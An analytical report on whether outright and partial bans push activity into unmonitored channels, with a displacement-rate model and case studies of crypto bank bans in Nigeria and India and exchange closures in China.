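# Do Outright Bans on Digital Technologies Push Activity into Unmonitored Channels?

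## What a ban does and how displacement is measured

A ban on a digital technology is a law or regulation that forbids making, selling or using it. Governments have banned cryptocurrencies, file-sharing sites, messaging apps and, more recently, particular AI services, usually out of concern about fraud, capital flight or the loss of control over information. Some users stop, while others continue through channels the authorities cannot monitor, which economists and criminologists call displacement.

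How many people do each is an empirical question, and cryptocurrency offers an unusually long record to study. Nigeria and India cut crypto firms off from banks, while China closed its exchanges and later outlawed coin mining. Proposals to ban freely downloadable AI models, or to limit the computing power available for AI, raise the same question, but there is much less data to answer it.

### How money gets into crypto and out again

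A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people can send to each other without a bank. A network of computers keeps a shared public record of the transfers, called the blockchain. In bitcoin, the oldest and largest cryptocurrency, people called miners earn new coins by running the computers that maintain this record. The computing power they devote to the network is called its hash rate.

Most people buy bitcoin through a centralised exchange, a company that holds customers' funds and matches their trades. Suppose a woman in Lagos wants some. She sends naira from her bank account to the exchange, which credits her balance, and she buys from another customer. Dufouleur (2026), an economist at the Banque de France, explains in *Bitcoin Market Segmentation and Regulatory Effect* that the exchange enters the trade in its own ledger, and the blockchain records something only when a customer moves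 coins out, to her own wallet or to another exchange. To cash out, she sells the coins for naira and withdraws the money to her bank. Her bank and the exchange therefore both know about her trading. A government can give orders to the bank, and also to the exchange unless it is offshore, meaning that it sits outside the user's country and ignores that country's rules.

A wallet holds the secret keys that authorise transfers. Exchanges keep the keys for their customers, but people can also keep their own. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) defines an unhosted wallet as one whose user has exclusive control of the keys. FATF's standards place duties on intermediaries but, with exceptions such as sanctions, not on individuals, so when two people with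 unhosted wallets pay each other, no firm has to check who they are.

A peer-to-peer (P2P) platform falls between an exchange and a bare wallet. A seller posts an offer, as on a classified-ads site, and the platform locks up her coins. A buyer pays her directly by bank transfer, mobile money or cash, and the platform releases the coins once she confirms the payment. The platform never handles national currency, so it doesn't need a bank account for its customers' money.

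Much of what people trade this way is stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady price, nearly always one US dollar. Issuers usually take in dollars, keep them or government bonds in reserve, and promise to redeem each token at face value. FATF put the value of all stablecoins at 316 billion dollars in October 2025 and their share of blockchain transaction volume that year at 30%. Stablecoins let people whose own currency is losing value hold a dollar balance without a dollar bank account. They also let people keep money in crypto without exposure to bitcoin's price swings, which may reduce their need to convert it back through a bank.

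### Open weights and compute

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. If the model is hosted, the developer keeps the file and users send requests over the internet, so the developer can log requests, refuse them, or close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone with a suitable machine can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot see how they use it or take back the copies.

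The industry calls the specialised chips and data centres that train and run these models "compute". Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so their production is a chokepoint, a stage that most of an activity must pass through and that few actors control. Banks are also a chokepoint for crypto. A hosted model is roughly comparable to an exchange and a downloaded one to an unhosted wallet, although a wallet's transfers leave a public trace, unlike the use of a downloaded model.

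### Bans, partial bans, taxes and licences

An outright, or general, ban forbids an activity altogether. Algeria's ban on crypto is one of the clearest examples. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a July 2025 law made it a crime to own, issue, trade, mine or promote crypto, punishable by up to a year in prison and fines of up to about $7,700.

The kind of partial ban relevant to Nigeria and India forbids some actors, usually banks, from serving an activity that individuals may still lawfully pursue. Dufouleur puts bans on buying coins by credit card, or on paying for goods with coins, in the same category as bank bans, but their effects are quite different. A ban on paying for groceries in bitcoin leaves the exchanges open and their records intact, whereas a bank ban cuts exchanges off from their customers' money.

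Taxes and licences leave the activity legal. India now taxes crypto gains at 30%, according to ICIJ. Japan requires exchanges to register with its financial regulator, verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. The European Union has required crypto companies to hold a licence under a single set of rules since the end of 2024. A licence tends to produce records, because companies must keep them to stay in business. If a tax is heavy enough and a foreign platform does not collect it, traders have much the same reason to leave as they would under a ban.

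The Atlantic Council's *Cryptocurrency Regulation Tracker*, last updated in July 2025, covers 75 countries chosen for the size of their economies or their high use of crypto. The Council, a Washington think tank, lists 45 where crypto is legal, 20 with a partial ban and 10 with a general ban. Forbidding a single crypto activity is enough to put a country in the partial category. The Council also infers from high adoption in restrictive countries that bans are generally ineffective, but this does not follow unless we know what adoption would have been without them.

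FATF (2026) reports a broader July survey of governments. Of the 144 jurisdictions that described their approach, 95 permit crypto and the firms that deal in it, 12 prohibit them in part, 21 prohibit them outright, and 16 had not decided. FATF sees a steady rise in prohibition, from 11% of respondents in 2023 to 20% in 2025 and 23% in 2026. But the percentage rose between 2025 and 2026 only because the number of respondents fell from 163 to 144. The number reporting a full or partial prohibition was 33 in both years, although full prohibitions rose from 17 to 21.

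A prohibition may also be weakly enforced. Of the 21 jurisdictions with full prohibitions, 16 told FATF that they had taken some supervisory or enforcement action against illegal operators, compared with 9 of 17 a year earlier. But FATF says in its own summary that prohibiting jurisdictions made no progress on this point, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Any estimate of a ban's effect is therefore an estimate for a particular rule with a particular level of enforcement.

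### The displacement rate

Call a channel monitored if its operator identifies users, keeps records and answers to the authority that made the rule. A channel that lacks one or more of these features is unmonitored. Let M and U be the monitored and unmonitored volumes of an activity after a ban, and let M* and U* be what those volumes would have been at the same date without it. The displacement rate is then

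d = (U − U*) / (M* − M)

or, in words, the part of the activity driven out of monitored channels that turns up in unmonitored ones.

Suppose that without a ban, a market would have 90 units of monitored trade and 10 of unmonitored trade. With the ban, it has 10 units of monitored trade and 50 of unmonitored trade. The ban has reduced monitored trade by 80 units and increased unmonitored trade by 40, so d = 40/80 = 0.5. Total trade has fallen from 100 units to 60, and the unmonitored share has risen from 10% to 83%.

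A ban can shrink an activity and also hide most of what remains, so a minister could call the ban a success based on the 40% drop while a critic calls it a failure based on the 83%, and both would be using accurate numbers. Much of the disagreement over whether bans "work" comes from people quoting only one of these figures.

Climate economists worry that a carbon tax in one country will push steelmaking into another, and they measure this carbon leakage with a ratio of the same form as d. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines it as the rise in emissions outside the countries taking action divided by the fall inside them. If leakage exceeds 100%, the policy increases total emissions. Estimates from the models that the IPCC reviewed vary widely. One model put leakage from the Kyoto Protocol at 5–15%, and another, which assumed identical products and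 increasing returns to scale in heavy industry, put it at 25–130%.

Other studies in the same review argued that high leakage was unlikely because transport costs, local market conditions and incomplete information favour producers who stay put. Transport costs don't limit the movement of crypto tokens or AI model weights, but incomplete information still discourages displacement, because a trader who loses access to an exchange has to find a stranger to trade with and a reason to trust them.

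Criminologists use a related measure, the weighted displacement quotient, which compares crime in a targeted area, a surrounding buffer zone and a control area. Its sign convention is the reverse of d's. In the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, a value between 0 and −1 means that displacement offset part of the gain, and a value beyond −1 means that it offset all of it. A positive value means that crime fell in the buffer zone too. The Center cites an evaluation of a British neighbourhood programme in which 23% of 383 buffer zones showed this spillover of benefits and only 2% showed displacement.

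So d can be negative, and a ban does not necessarily push activity elsewhere. A crypto ban might deter people who were already trading through unmonitored channels, or leave them with fewer trading partners. It would be rash to apply the British percentages to crypto, though, because moving from an exchange to a P2P platform may require only another app, whereas a burglar who moves to the next estate has to learn the streets.

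### When displacement cancels the gain

Whether a given d is good or bad depends on how much worse the hidden activity is. Count the harm from one unit of monitored activity as 1, and suppose that a unit of unmonitored activity does k times as much. Total harm is M* + kU* without the ban and M + kU with it. The change is therefore

k(U − U*) − (M* − M) = (M* − M)(kd − 1)

If the ban reduces monitored activity, so that M* − M is positive, total harm falls only when d is less than 1/k.

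If k is 1.5, the break-even rate is 0.67 and the ban in the example improves matters. If k is 3, the break-even rate falls to 0.33 and the same ban, with the same effect on behaviour, makes matters a third worse.

| | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored activity | 90 | 10 |
| Unmonitored activity | 10 | 50 |
| Total activity | 100 | 60 |
| Unmonitored share | 10% | 83% |
| Total harm if k = 1.5 | 105 | 85 |
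| Total harm if k = 3 | 120 | 160 |

The argument has a precedent in the debate over drug laws. MacCoun (2011), in *Comments on "Rethinking America's Illegal Drug Policy"*, observes that opponents of legalisation talk about the risk of more use, while supporters talk about less harm per dose. Total harm is the average harm per dose multiplied by the number of doses, so a change in the law can raise or lower it.

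The algebra identifies the numbers needed to settle the matter but does not supply them, and k is at least as hard to estimate as d. In 2021 FATF found that the illicit share of transactions appeared potentially higher for peer-to-peer transfers than for those involving a regulated firm, which hints that k exceeds 1 for crypto. But that comparison describes people who were already using unmonitored channels, some of them because they had something to hide. k should describe the people a ban pushes there, who may be ordinary savers. Their trading could be no more harmful than before, except that they are now easier to rob and the police have lost their records. k could even be below 1 if the exchange was encouraging reckless speculation and the peer-to-peer market is too cumbersome for it.

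Some harms are also hard to put on one scale. MacCoun makes this point about drugs, where only part of the harm can be quantified and a change in the law can shift harm between neighbourhoods and age groups. The formula also leaves out any benefit the activity gave the people who stopped.

### Why the volumes are hard to observe

Of the four volumes in the ratio, M is the easy one to measure, since monitored firms keep books. U is hard to measure because it covers unmonitored activity. In 2021 FATF asked seven blockchain analysis companies for data on peer-to-peer transfers. Crowdfund Insider's *Blockchain Analysis Providers' Data Reveals Dramatic Variations* reports that their figures differed so much that FATF found it difficult to draw clear conclusions. FATF could not determine the size of the peer-to-peer sector and found no clear evidence of a shift towards it. Five years later FATF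 still described the data on the scale of such transfers as limited.

Errors of this kind matter. If U in the example could range from 30 to 70, then d could range from 0.25 to 0.75, which includes the break-even points for both k = 1.5 and k = 3. The deepest channels leave almost nothing to count. ICIJ reporters found couriers, often booked through the messaging app Telegram, who bring customers bundles of cash in exchange for crypto. The couriers were operating in Miami, Washington, New York, Montreal and London, all in countries that do not ban crypto, a reminder that U* is never zero.

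M* and U* cannot be observed, because they are the volumes that would have occurred without the ban. Using the volumes from just before the ban instead can be badly misleading in a growing market. The number of bitcoin addresses active each day rose from about 572,400 in June 2019 to over a million in April 2021, according to FATF (2021), which conceded that it "cannot examine the counterfactual" when it asked how its own standards had affected the industry. Suppose the market in the example would have doubled without the ban, to 180 monitored units and 20 unmonitored. Then d is 30/170, or about 0.18, but an analyst who used the pre-ban volumes would report 0.5. If there are similar countries that had no ban, comparing with them helps to estimate M* and U*.

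The unit of measurement can also distort estimates of displacement. Most published figures are in dollars, and dollar volumes rise with the price of bitcoin. If people trade 1,000 coins a month and the price goes from 10,000 to 40,000 dollars, the monthly volume rises from 10 million to 40 million dollars even though they trade no more coins. Soon after a ban, an observer could easily mistake that rise for displaced trading. Counting coins has the opposite fault, because a person who puts 50 dollars a month into bitcoin buys fewer coins as the price rises. Local-currency totals rise when the currency loses value. Numbers of users or trades are probably better guides, where available.

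Exchange volume and P2P volume do not measure quite the same thing either. A customer on an exchange may buy and sell the same coin ten times in a week, and every trade counts towards M. If she moves to a P2P platform after a ban, buys once and holds, the ratio will show very little displacement, even though she owns as much crypto as before.

Activity described as "P2P" can still be monitored. FATF uses the term for transfers that involve no regulated intermediary, such as a payment between two unhosted wallets. In the industry, it usually means a sale between individuals through a platform, and a platform that holds the coins until payment arrives may also have a copy of each party's passport. Police who can compel such a platform to open its files may learn more than they would from a bank statement. If the platform is abroad and does not answer their requests, they cannot monitor the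 channel even though the records exist.

Unhosted wallets present the reverse situation. Anyone can read their transfers on a public blockchain, but, as ICIJ's *What is The Coin Laundry investigation?* explains, the addresses are effectively anonymous when investigators cannot find out who is behind them. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at an address even when they do not know its owner. FATF suggests that freezes of addresses linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard in mid-2025 may push sanctioned Iranian users towards DAI, a stablecoin with no freeze function. A simple count of "P2P volume" would not capture such displacement from one partly visible channel to another that is harder to control.

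## How bank bans moved crypto trading to peer-to-peer markets in Nigeria and India

In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, ordered banks to stop serving anyone who dealt in cryptocurrency. The Central Bank of Nigeria (CBN) gave banks a similar order in February 2021. Neither order made it a crime to own coins or sell them to a friend. Exchanges lost much of their business, and some of it moved to peer-to-peer (P2P) markets, where buyers pay sellers directly. The amount that moved is considerably less certain than news coverage at the time implied.

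### The two orders

On 6 April 2018, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) issued a circular barring the institutions it regulates from dealing in virtual currencies or providing any service that helps others deal in them. The banned services included opening accounts for exchanges, accepting tokens as collateral for loans, and transferring or receiving money "relating to purchase/sale" of virtual currencies. Banks that already had such clients got three months, until 6 July, to drop them. Justice Ramasubramanian quotes the circular in full in *Internet and Mobile Association of India Versus Reserve Bank of India*, the 2020 Supreme Court judgment that overturned it.

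The last item on that list, read literally, covers one private person paying another for bitcoin, which is how most P2P traders settle. The exchanges read it more narrowly. Nischal Shetty, founder of the Mumbai exchange WazirX, said the RBI had only said that exchanges could not have banking services (Murali, 2018, *One of India's oldest cryptocurrency exchanges is shutting down*). Another founder said his company broke no rule because it charged its fees in crypto instead of rupees (Jain, *How investors are coming into cryptocurrency market despite RBI's ban*). They may have been right about their own accounts, but their customers' banks were still processing payments that the RBI had told them to refuse, and could do so only because they didn't know what the payments were for.

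The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Letter to All Deposit Money Banks* (2021), which took effect at once, reminded banks that they must not deal in crypto or facilitate payments for exchanges. It also told them to identify the people and companies "transacting in or operating" exchanges and close their accounts immediately. *The CBN Letter on Cryptocurrency* (2021), by the Nigerian law firm Templars, concluded that banks risked fines or even their licences, while the only stated sanction for customers was the loss of their accounts. The firm could not tell whether one small purchase years earlier was enough for a customer to lose an account.

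Two days later, the CBN made it less clear what Nigerians were allowed to do. According to TheCable's *No going back on cryptocurrencies, CBN fires back at critics*, it said that the letter contained no new restrictions, since a January 2017 circular had already forbidden banks to hold or trade crypto. It also called the use of cryptocurrencies a direct contravention of existing law. Templars replied that the market had understood the 2017 circular to cover only what banks did on their own account or platforms. The CBN later said that it was not discouraging people from trading and that the prohibition applied only to financial institutions, as CryptoPotato's *Nigeria Hits $1.5 Billion in P2P Trading Volume Despite Crypto Trading Ban* reports. Nigeria's securities regulator maintained in SEC Nigeria's *Press Release On Cryptocurrencies* (2021) that trading in digital assets fell within its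 remit and that this was consistent with the CBN's letter.

Both central banks had reason to expect that bans would push crypto activity into other channels. In 2015, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) advised governments to consider whether a prohibition would drive crypto payments underground, beyond the reach of money-laundering controls. Ramasubramanian recounts that advice in his history of the Indian order.

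### A peer-to-peer trade, step by step

Suppose a woman in Mumbai wanted to sell bitcoin for rupees on WazirX in late 2018. According to Murali and Jain, the platform would lock her coins in escrow, find a buyer and show him her bank details. He would then send rupees directly from his bank account to hers. Once she confirmed the payment, the platform would release the coins to him and keep a fee of around 0.1%, in crypto.

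The table compares what others could learn from this trade, from the same sale on an ordinary exchange, and from a sale the two people arranged in a chat group.

| Step | Ordinary exchange | P2P platform | Chat group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides meet | The exchange knows both customers | The platform knows both accounts, and both people if it checks identities | Only members of the group can read the offer |
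| The seller commits the coins | The exchange already holds them | The platform locks them in escrow | One side has to trust the other |
| The buyer pays | The bank sees a payment to a crypto company | The bank sees a payment to a private person | The bank sees the same, or nothing if the buyer pays cash |
| The coins change hands | The exchange updates its ledger | The platform updates its ledger | The blockchain shows a transfer between two addresses, without names |
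| The police investigate | They can ask the bank or the exchange for all its crypto customers | They can ask the platform, if it is within their reach | They have to start from a phone, a bank account or an informer |

Banks lose the most information when trading moves to peer-to-peer markets. A compliance officer can easily recognise payments to an exchange and quickly add them up, but a payment to a private person could be for something else, such as rent. Nigerian traders tried to keep their payments hard to identify. One told Quartz, a month after the CBN's letter, that he and others removed any mention of crypto from their payment details because a bank that noticed would lock them out. They also rounded their payments to whole naira, since odd fractions suggest a sum converted from another currency.

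New Lines Magazine's *The Rise and Fall of Cryptocurrency in Nigeria* describes a trader, given the alias Simeon, whose buyer forgot this precaution. In 2023 Simeon sold 349.5 units of Tether, a dollar stablecoin, on the P2P market of Binance, the world's largest exchange. The buyer sent him the exact amount, 269,191.89 naira. When his bank froze the account and asked where the money came from, Simeon said he had sold curtain fabric. The bank asked for the sender's receipt, which he could not get, and the account was still frozen more than a year later. The buyer's money was linked to the theft of 8 billion naira from Access Bank, and the same investigation caught up hundreds of other traders who knew nothing about the theft.

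So the authorities could still trace P2P money through individual bank accounts once they had a reason to look, but they had lost an easy way to find crypto traders in general. Banks tried to guess which customers were trading crypto. *Nigerian Bitcoin P2P weekly trading volume drops by 43%* (Adesina, 2021) describes a memo in which one Nigerian bank gave its staff 20 warning signs, including many incoming payments a day from different people and higher sales than expected for a small company. A busy market stall would show both of these signs. The ban also gave honest traders a motive to lie to their banks, as Simeon did, and false descriptions make the records less useful for catching thieves and money launderers.

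### Nigerian volumes under the ban

Most published figures for Nigerian P2P trading come from UsefulTulips, a website that counted bitcoin trades on two foreign platforms, Paxful and LocalBitcoins. *Nigerian Bitcoin P2P surges by 15% since CBN Crypto ban* (Nairametrics, 2021) put the first month's trading at about $31 million. *Nigeria continues to lead crypto peer-to-peer transactions* (Techpoint Africa) gives $99.1 million for the first quarter of 2021. *Nigeria Is the Lion of Africa in Bitcoin P2P Trading* (Adesina, 2021) gives $204 million for the first half of the year, which leaves about $105 million for the second quarter. At the ban's first anniversary, *Despite CBN ban, Nigeria's Bitcoin P2P trades rose by 16%* (CryptoSlate) put the total at around $400 million. Trading on the two platforms therefore seems to have run at roughly $100 million a quarter, with a modest early rise and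 little growth afterward.

An annual rise of 16% is small given that bitcoin's average price more than tripled between the year before the letter and the year after. The number of coins that Nigerians traded on these platforms must have fallen by about two-thirds, though that exaggerates the decline because people tend to budget in naira rather than coins. Still, these figures show little sign of a rush to Paxful and LocalBitcoins. In the first month, bitcoin's price rose by more than a third, over twice as fast as the trading volume. Quartz found that weekly trading on LocalBitcoins in March 2021 was just over 1 billion naira, or $2.6 million, about the same as before the ban.

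User counts are less sensitive to crypto prices than trading volume is, and they rose faster. According to a Reuters report that TechCentral carried in October 2021, Paxful's Nigerian volume rose 57% in the year to June, while its number of users rose 83%. The average user was therefore trading about 14% less in dollars, as one would expect if many small savers had just joined. However, about seven of those twelve months came before the CBN's letter. A Paxful manager told Adesina that volume rose 23% between the letter and July.

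The months before the ban were also unusual. In October 2020, young Nigerians demonstrated against police brutality in the #EndSARS protests. New Lines Magazine recounts that the CBN suspended the bank accounts of people linked to the protests, and that protesters turned to donations in crypto. The protests bias a before-and-after comparison in two directions. They raised trading volumes before the ban, which makes the later growth look smaller. They also showed many people how to use crypto and why they might need it, so trading would probably have kept growing in 2021 without a ban. Condia, a Nigerian technology publication, mentions the protests as a possible motive for the ban. If that is right, the CBN acted because crypto was spreading, and some of the growth after the ban was a continuation of that trend.

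In May 2021, Nigeria's inflation rate was 17.93%, dollars were hard to obtain, and a devaluation had taken the naira to a record low. These conditions would also have increased demand on both exchanges and P2P platforms, so comparing P2P volumes before and after the ban overstates the ban's effect by including growth that the weak currency caused.

The biggest gap in the UsefulTulips data, however, leads it to understate P2P trading, because the site did not count Binance. Adesina, citing Binance's own data, reports that the exchange's P2P users across Africa increased by 2,228% between January and April 2021, with Nigeria playing a major part. An increase that large usually starts from a small number, and Binance gave no volumes. Still, it is the clearest sign of a sudden move to P2P in the Nigerian data, and the timing fits the ban. A 2024 Techpoint Africa article describes P2P features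 on exchanges as a response to the CBN's letter, but Binance must already have had some African P2P users in January, since the increase is measured from then.

Even for Paxful, the counts differ. BitKE's *Nigerians Traded $1.1 Billion on Paxful Despite Bitcoin Ban* gives the company's own figure for its Nigerian trading in 2021 as $760 million, nearly double the UsefulTulips total for Paxful and LocalBitcoins together. Trades in other coins may explain part of the difference, but the bitcoin figures differ too. Coinspeaker's *Are Nigerians Moved by Federal Government Restriction on Crypto Transactions?* puts Paxful's bitcoin trading in the first quarter of 2022 at $185 million, up 5.71% from a year earlier. That implies $175 million in the first quarter of 2021, when UsefulTulips counted $99.1 million on both platforms. Whichever count is right, growth was slow in the second year of the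 ban. Paxful's figure for the first half of 2022 was a little over $400 million, close to its rate in 2021.

Some of the numbers that circulated at the time were misleading. Techpoint Africa's coverage shows that the $1.5 billion CryptoPotato's headline said was traded "despite" the ban was Nigeria's all-time total on Paxful, which included years of trading before the CBN's letter.

In November 2021 Adesina reported that weekly P2P volume had fallen by 43%, to $9.4 million, after the CBN told banks on 3 November to freeze the accounts of individual traders. The order may well have frightened people, but volume could also have fallen because it was unusually high the week before. A 43% fall implies about $16.5 million that week, roughly twice the weekly average of about $7.8 million for the first half of the year, and $9.4 million is still above that average.

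Chainalysis, which traces transfers on blockchains, made much larger estimates. CryptoSlate's *Currency devaluation in Nigeria is driving a crypto boom in the country* reports Chainalysis's finding that Nigerians received $684 million worth of crypto in December 2020 and $2.4 billion in May 2021, three and a half times as much. Bitcoin's average price about doubled between those months, and the average price of ether, the second-largest coin, rose more than fourfold, so prices alone could account for most or all of the increase. These totals also don't measure P2P trading. Paxful and LocalBitcoins were handling about $34 million a month by UsefulTulips' count, less than 2% of what Chainalysis counted in May. The rest could be anything from freelancers' wages to transfers between a trader's own accounts.

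The monthly change that Reuters cited from Chainalysis is even weaker evidence. The value of crypto sent from Nigeria rose 17% from February to March 2021, to $132 million, but March has three more days, so the daily average rose by less than 6%.

Stronger evidence comes from a later Chainalysis estimate, reported by the African crypto news site Mariblock, that nearly $60 billion in crypto was received in Nigeria between July 2022 and June 2023, entirely within the ban. That is about $5 billion a month, twice the figure for May 2021, even though bitcoin cost about half as much. Blockchains don't record nationality, so Chainalysis has to infer the country, and its methods may have changed between the two estimates. Even with a wide margin of error, Nigerians appear to have used more crypto during that period than in the ban's first months.

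### How much of Nigeria's exchange trading moved

To calculate a displacement rate from these volumes, we need to know how much monitored trading the ban removed. Luno, one of the largest exchanges in the country, disabled naira deposits and withdrawals. BusinessDay, a Lagos newspaper, reported that about 3.5 million customers were affected at Luno and its rival Quidax. Luno's customers could still trade their existing balances, but BitKE's *Liquidity Drops to a Third* reports that the exchange's volume fell to a third of its former level. Condia found that three other local exchanges handled a combined total of just over $400 million in 2020, and estimated the whole local market that year at more than $1.5 billion.

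If the ban removed $1.5 billion a year of exchange trading, and the rise of 16% on Paxful and LocalBitcoins, worth about $55 million, was all displacement, the displacement rate was 4%. Counting only the three exchanges whose figures Condia had, it was 14%. Paxful's own data give a higher range. If its $760 million in 2021 was 57% more than in the year before, the gain was about $276 million, which implies a rate between 18% and 69%. (This treats the year to June as if it were the calendar year, so it is rough.)

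None of these figures includes Binance or the chat groups. For displacement to reach 100% of a $1.5 billion loss, those channels would have had to gain $3 million to $4 million a day, which is not implausible for a country of over 200 million people. But all the estimates assume that P2P trading would not have grown without the ban. In a year when the price of bitcoin more than tripled, P2P trading might have grown by 16% or 57% anyway, in which case none of that growth was displacement.

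The Nigerian data are therefore compatible with almost any rate, from about zero to more than 100%, but the lowest values don't fit well with the other evidence. A survey of 360 Nigerian crypto investors by the exchange KuCoin, which S&P Global cites, found that nearly two-thirds had used ordinary money to buy coins on P2P exchanges. KuCoin runs a P2P market itself, and investors who answer an exchange's survey are not typical Nigerians. But if P2P platforms had absorbed only a twentieth of the lost trade, it would be surprising for so many of these investors to have bought coins that way, and even more surprising for total crypto receipts to double while the banks were closed to the industry.

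### India, where less seems to have moved

India's ban took effect while the crypto market was falling. Bitcoin had lost more than half its value between January 2018 and the July deadline, and trading was declining in countries that had no ban. A trader who spoke to Murali blamed the slump on this correction rather than on the RBI.

According to Jain, more crypto changed hands in India on 8 July, just after the deadline, than on any day before the ban. He attributes this to panic selling, which opened price gaps that other traders could exploit. The spike is therefore not evidence that people had found a new place to trade. A deadline for any popular product would probably have a similar effect.

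Zebpay, one of India's oldest and largest exchanges, had more than 3 million users. It tried to survive by offering trades of one coin for another, which need no rupees, but closed its exchange at the end of September 2018. Its announcement said the curb on bank accounts had "crippled our, and our customer's, ability to transact business meaningfully". Baker McKenzie (2020), an international law firm, says that the RBI's order forced numerous exchanges to close before the court struck it down.

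WazirX instead launched a P2P service three days after the ban began. By the start of October it was handling about 40 bitcoin a day, which Murali values at nearly Rs 2 crore (20 million rupees, or about $270,000). Trading from India on Paxful peaked in September at Rs 50 lakh (5 million rupees) a week, or about $10,000 a day. Shetty said that WazirX's volumes were growing every week. This growth doesn't show that the ban deterred few investors, because WazirX would have gained customers when Zebpay, its biggest competitor, closed, even if most of Zebpay's 3 million users had given up crypto for good. Zee Business' *RBI ban on cryptocurrencies fails to deter investors?* nevertheless presented the growth as proof that the ban had scared off very few investors.

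The Next Web (2018) provides a rough benchmark for the lost trade. Two days before the deadline, it reported that CoinMarketCap, a site that tracks crypto prices, listed Zebpay's trading volume at about $5 million. This is almost certainly a daily figure, since the site normally reports volume over 24 hours. The table compares the new channels with this figure.

| Assumption | Monitored trade lost, per day | Unmonitored trade gained, per day | Displacement rate |
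|---|---|---|---|
| WazirX counts as monitored, and only Paxful as unmonitored | $4.73 million | $0.01 million | 0.2% |
| WazirX counts as unmonitored | $5 million | $0.28 million | 6% |
| Same, but Zebpay's trade would have halved without a ban | $2.5 million | $0.28 million | 11% |
| Same, and uncounted channels were three times as large as WazirX and Paxful together | $2.5 million | $1.12 million | 45% |

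The last row deliberately leans toward overestimating displacement. The multiple of three is a guess, meant to cover LocalBitcoins, the P2P services of other Indian exchanges and all informal trading. The table also treats the entire volume of WazirX and Paxful as new and leaves out the losses of exchanges other than Zebpay. Including those losses would lower the rates. It seems fairly safe to say that less than half of the lost trade had moved by the autumn of 2018, and probably far less. By the previous section's break-even calculation, a rate of 11% would mean that the ban reduced total harm unless hidden trading was about nine times as harmful as trading on an exchange.

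That estimate covers only the first three months. India's ban lasted until March 2020, and more trading may have moved to peer-to-peer markets as traders had time to find each other. Nigerians had more reason to keep trading from the start, because the naira was losing value quickly and dollars were scarce. Indians had less reason to continue in 2018, since bitcoin had been losing value all year.

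### Identified platforms, chat groups and cash

The first two rows of the table differ by a factor of about 30, only because WazirX is classified differently in each. It was an Indian company with an office in Mumbai, and it had the bank details of everyone who sold for rupees on its P2P market. Indian police could have asked it for records, much as they would have asked Zebpay. Koinex, Giottus and Instashift, also Indian, opened similar services. Judging by the volumes Murali reports, most of India's measurable P2P trade stayed with domestic companies. The banks no longer knew about this trade, but it was less hidden from the authorities than the word "underground" suggests.

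Some Indian trade did move to channels that were harder to monitor. Murali mentions Bisq and HodlHodl, which let strangers trade without handing their coins to a company, and sellers who accepted cash or gift cards. Jain found a private Telegram group where more than 5,000 traders exchanged prices and news by the minute. The group's size is weak evidence of how much its members traded, and many of them may also have used WazirX.

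The CBN gave Nigerian exchanges no time to redesign their business, whereas the RBI had given Indian ones three months. TechCabal's *How crypto startups survived the ban in Nigeria* (2025) counts 42 local and Africa-focused crypto startups in 2021, of which 26 later closed, changed their business or sold themselves to another company. The ban was only one cause. Binance and other foreign exchanges had been undercutting them on fees since 2020, and the collapse of the exchange FTX in 2022 hurt the whole industry. Quidax and Roqqu opened P2P markets during 2021. Busha, another local exchange, routed trades through merchants it had vetted, which let it monitor them.

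Luno at first refused to offer P2P trading, telling Nairametrics that it was "less visible for regulators" and would go against the spirit of the CBN's directive. Later in 2021 it began selling vouchers through a ticketing site, which let customers buy crypto with naira again, though they still could not cash out. It is unclear whether Yellow Card offered P2P trading. Reuters reported in 2021 that the company had adopted the P2P model in February, but a Yellow Card vice-president told TechCabal four years later that it had never done so because of the risk.

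Without Nigerian bank accounts, the surviving exchanges also kept customer deposits in banks abroad or held stablecoins with foreign firms such as Circle, and some obtained European licences to reassure those banks. A Nigerian supervisor would have needed another country's help to check whether an exchange really had its customers' money.

Paxful and LocalBitcoins vetted both sides of a trade, according to Reuters. Binance and Roqqu were less strict at first, according to TechCabal, and scams were common until platforms began to check traders' identities and ask for proof of funds. Peer-to-peer trading therefore became better documented as the ban went on, but much of the documentation was held abroad. Binance was collecting customers' identity documents by the time the Nigerian authorities confronted it in 2024. It refused to release information on its most active users in the country, New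 Lines Magazine reports, so the government still could not identify them.

TechCabal reports that Nigerians were buying bitcoin from traders on WhatsApp as early as 2017, before the ban, because few exchanges accepted naira. It says the P2P platforms of 2021 built the same arrangement into their apps. People shut out of an exchange could go back to traders they had used before. Within weeks of the CBN's letter, Quartz found people trading on WhatsApp and Telegram again, at the risk of fraud and inflated prices. Chainalysis acknowledged that its figures missed such deals and that Nigeria's use of crypto was probably higher than it had estimated.

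Nobody knows how much peer-to-peer trading in Nigeria took place outside the tracked platforms. Adebayo Juwon, a former FTX employee, said in Techpoint Africa's *A large volume of P2P takes place on WhatsApp* that more of it happened on WhatsApp than people assumed. Merchants agreed, and many told the publication that they traded over $1 million a day, with some of the biggest trading more than $5 million. They were speaking in early 2024, shortly after the bank ban had ended, and they had reason to exaggerate. But a single merchant who did trade $1 million a day would handle $365 million in a year, nearly as much as UsefulTulips counted for all of Nigeria on Paxful and LocalBitcoins in the first year of the ban.

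## How China's exchange closures moved trading

China began by barring its banks from dealing in crypto, as India and Nigeria did later. When that failed to slow trading, it closed the exchanges and eventually outlawed all crypto business. Chinese exchanges at one point recorded 98% of the world's bitcoin trading, and within 18 months they recorded almost none. But much of the recorded trading was fake, so it is hard to tell how much trading the closures ended and how much they moved elsewhere.

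### From a bank ban to a general ban

On 3 December 2013, the People's Bank of China, the country's central bank, and four other agencies barred banks and payment companies from dealing in bitcoin or serving those who did. The same notice classified bitcoin as a virtual commodity and left people free to trade it online, according to the Library of Congress. *The Looming Threat of China* (Kaiser, Jurado and Ledger, 2018) describes how exchanges got round the rule by selling voucher codes that customers could trade offline and redeem on the exchange, installing cash machines, and taking payments through corporate or even personal bank accounts. After a few months of confusion, trading began growing again.

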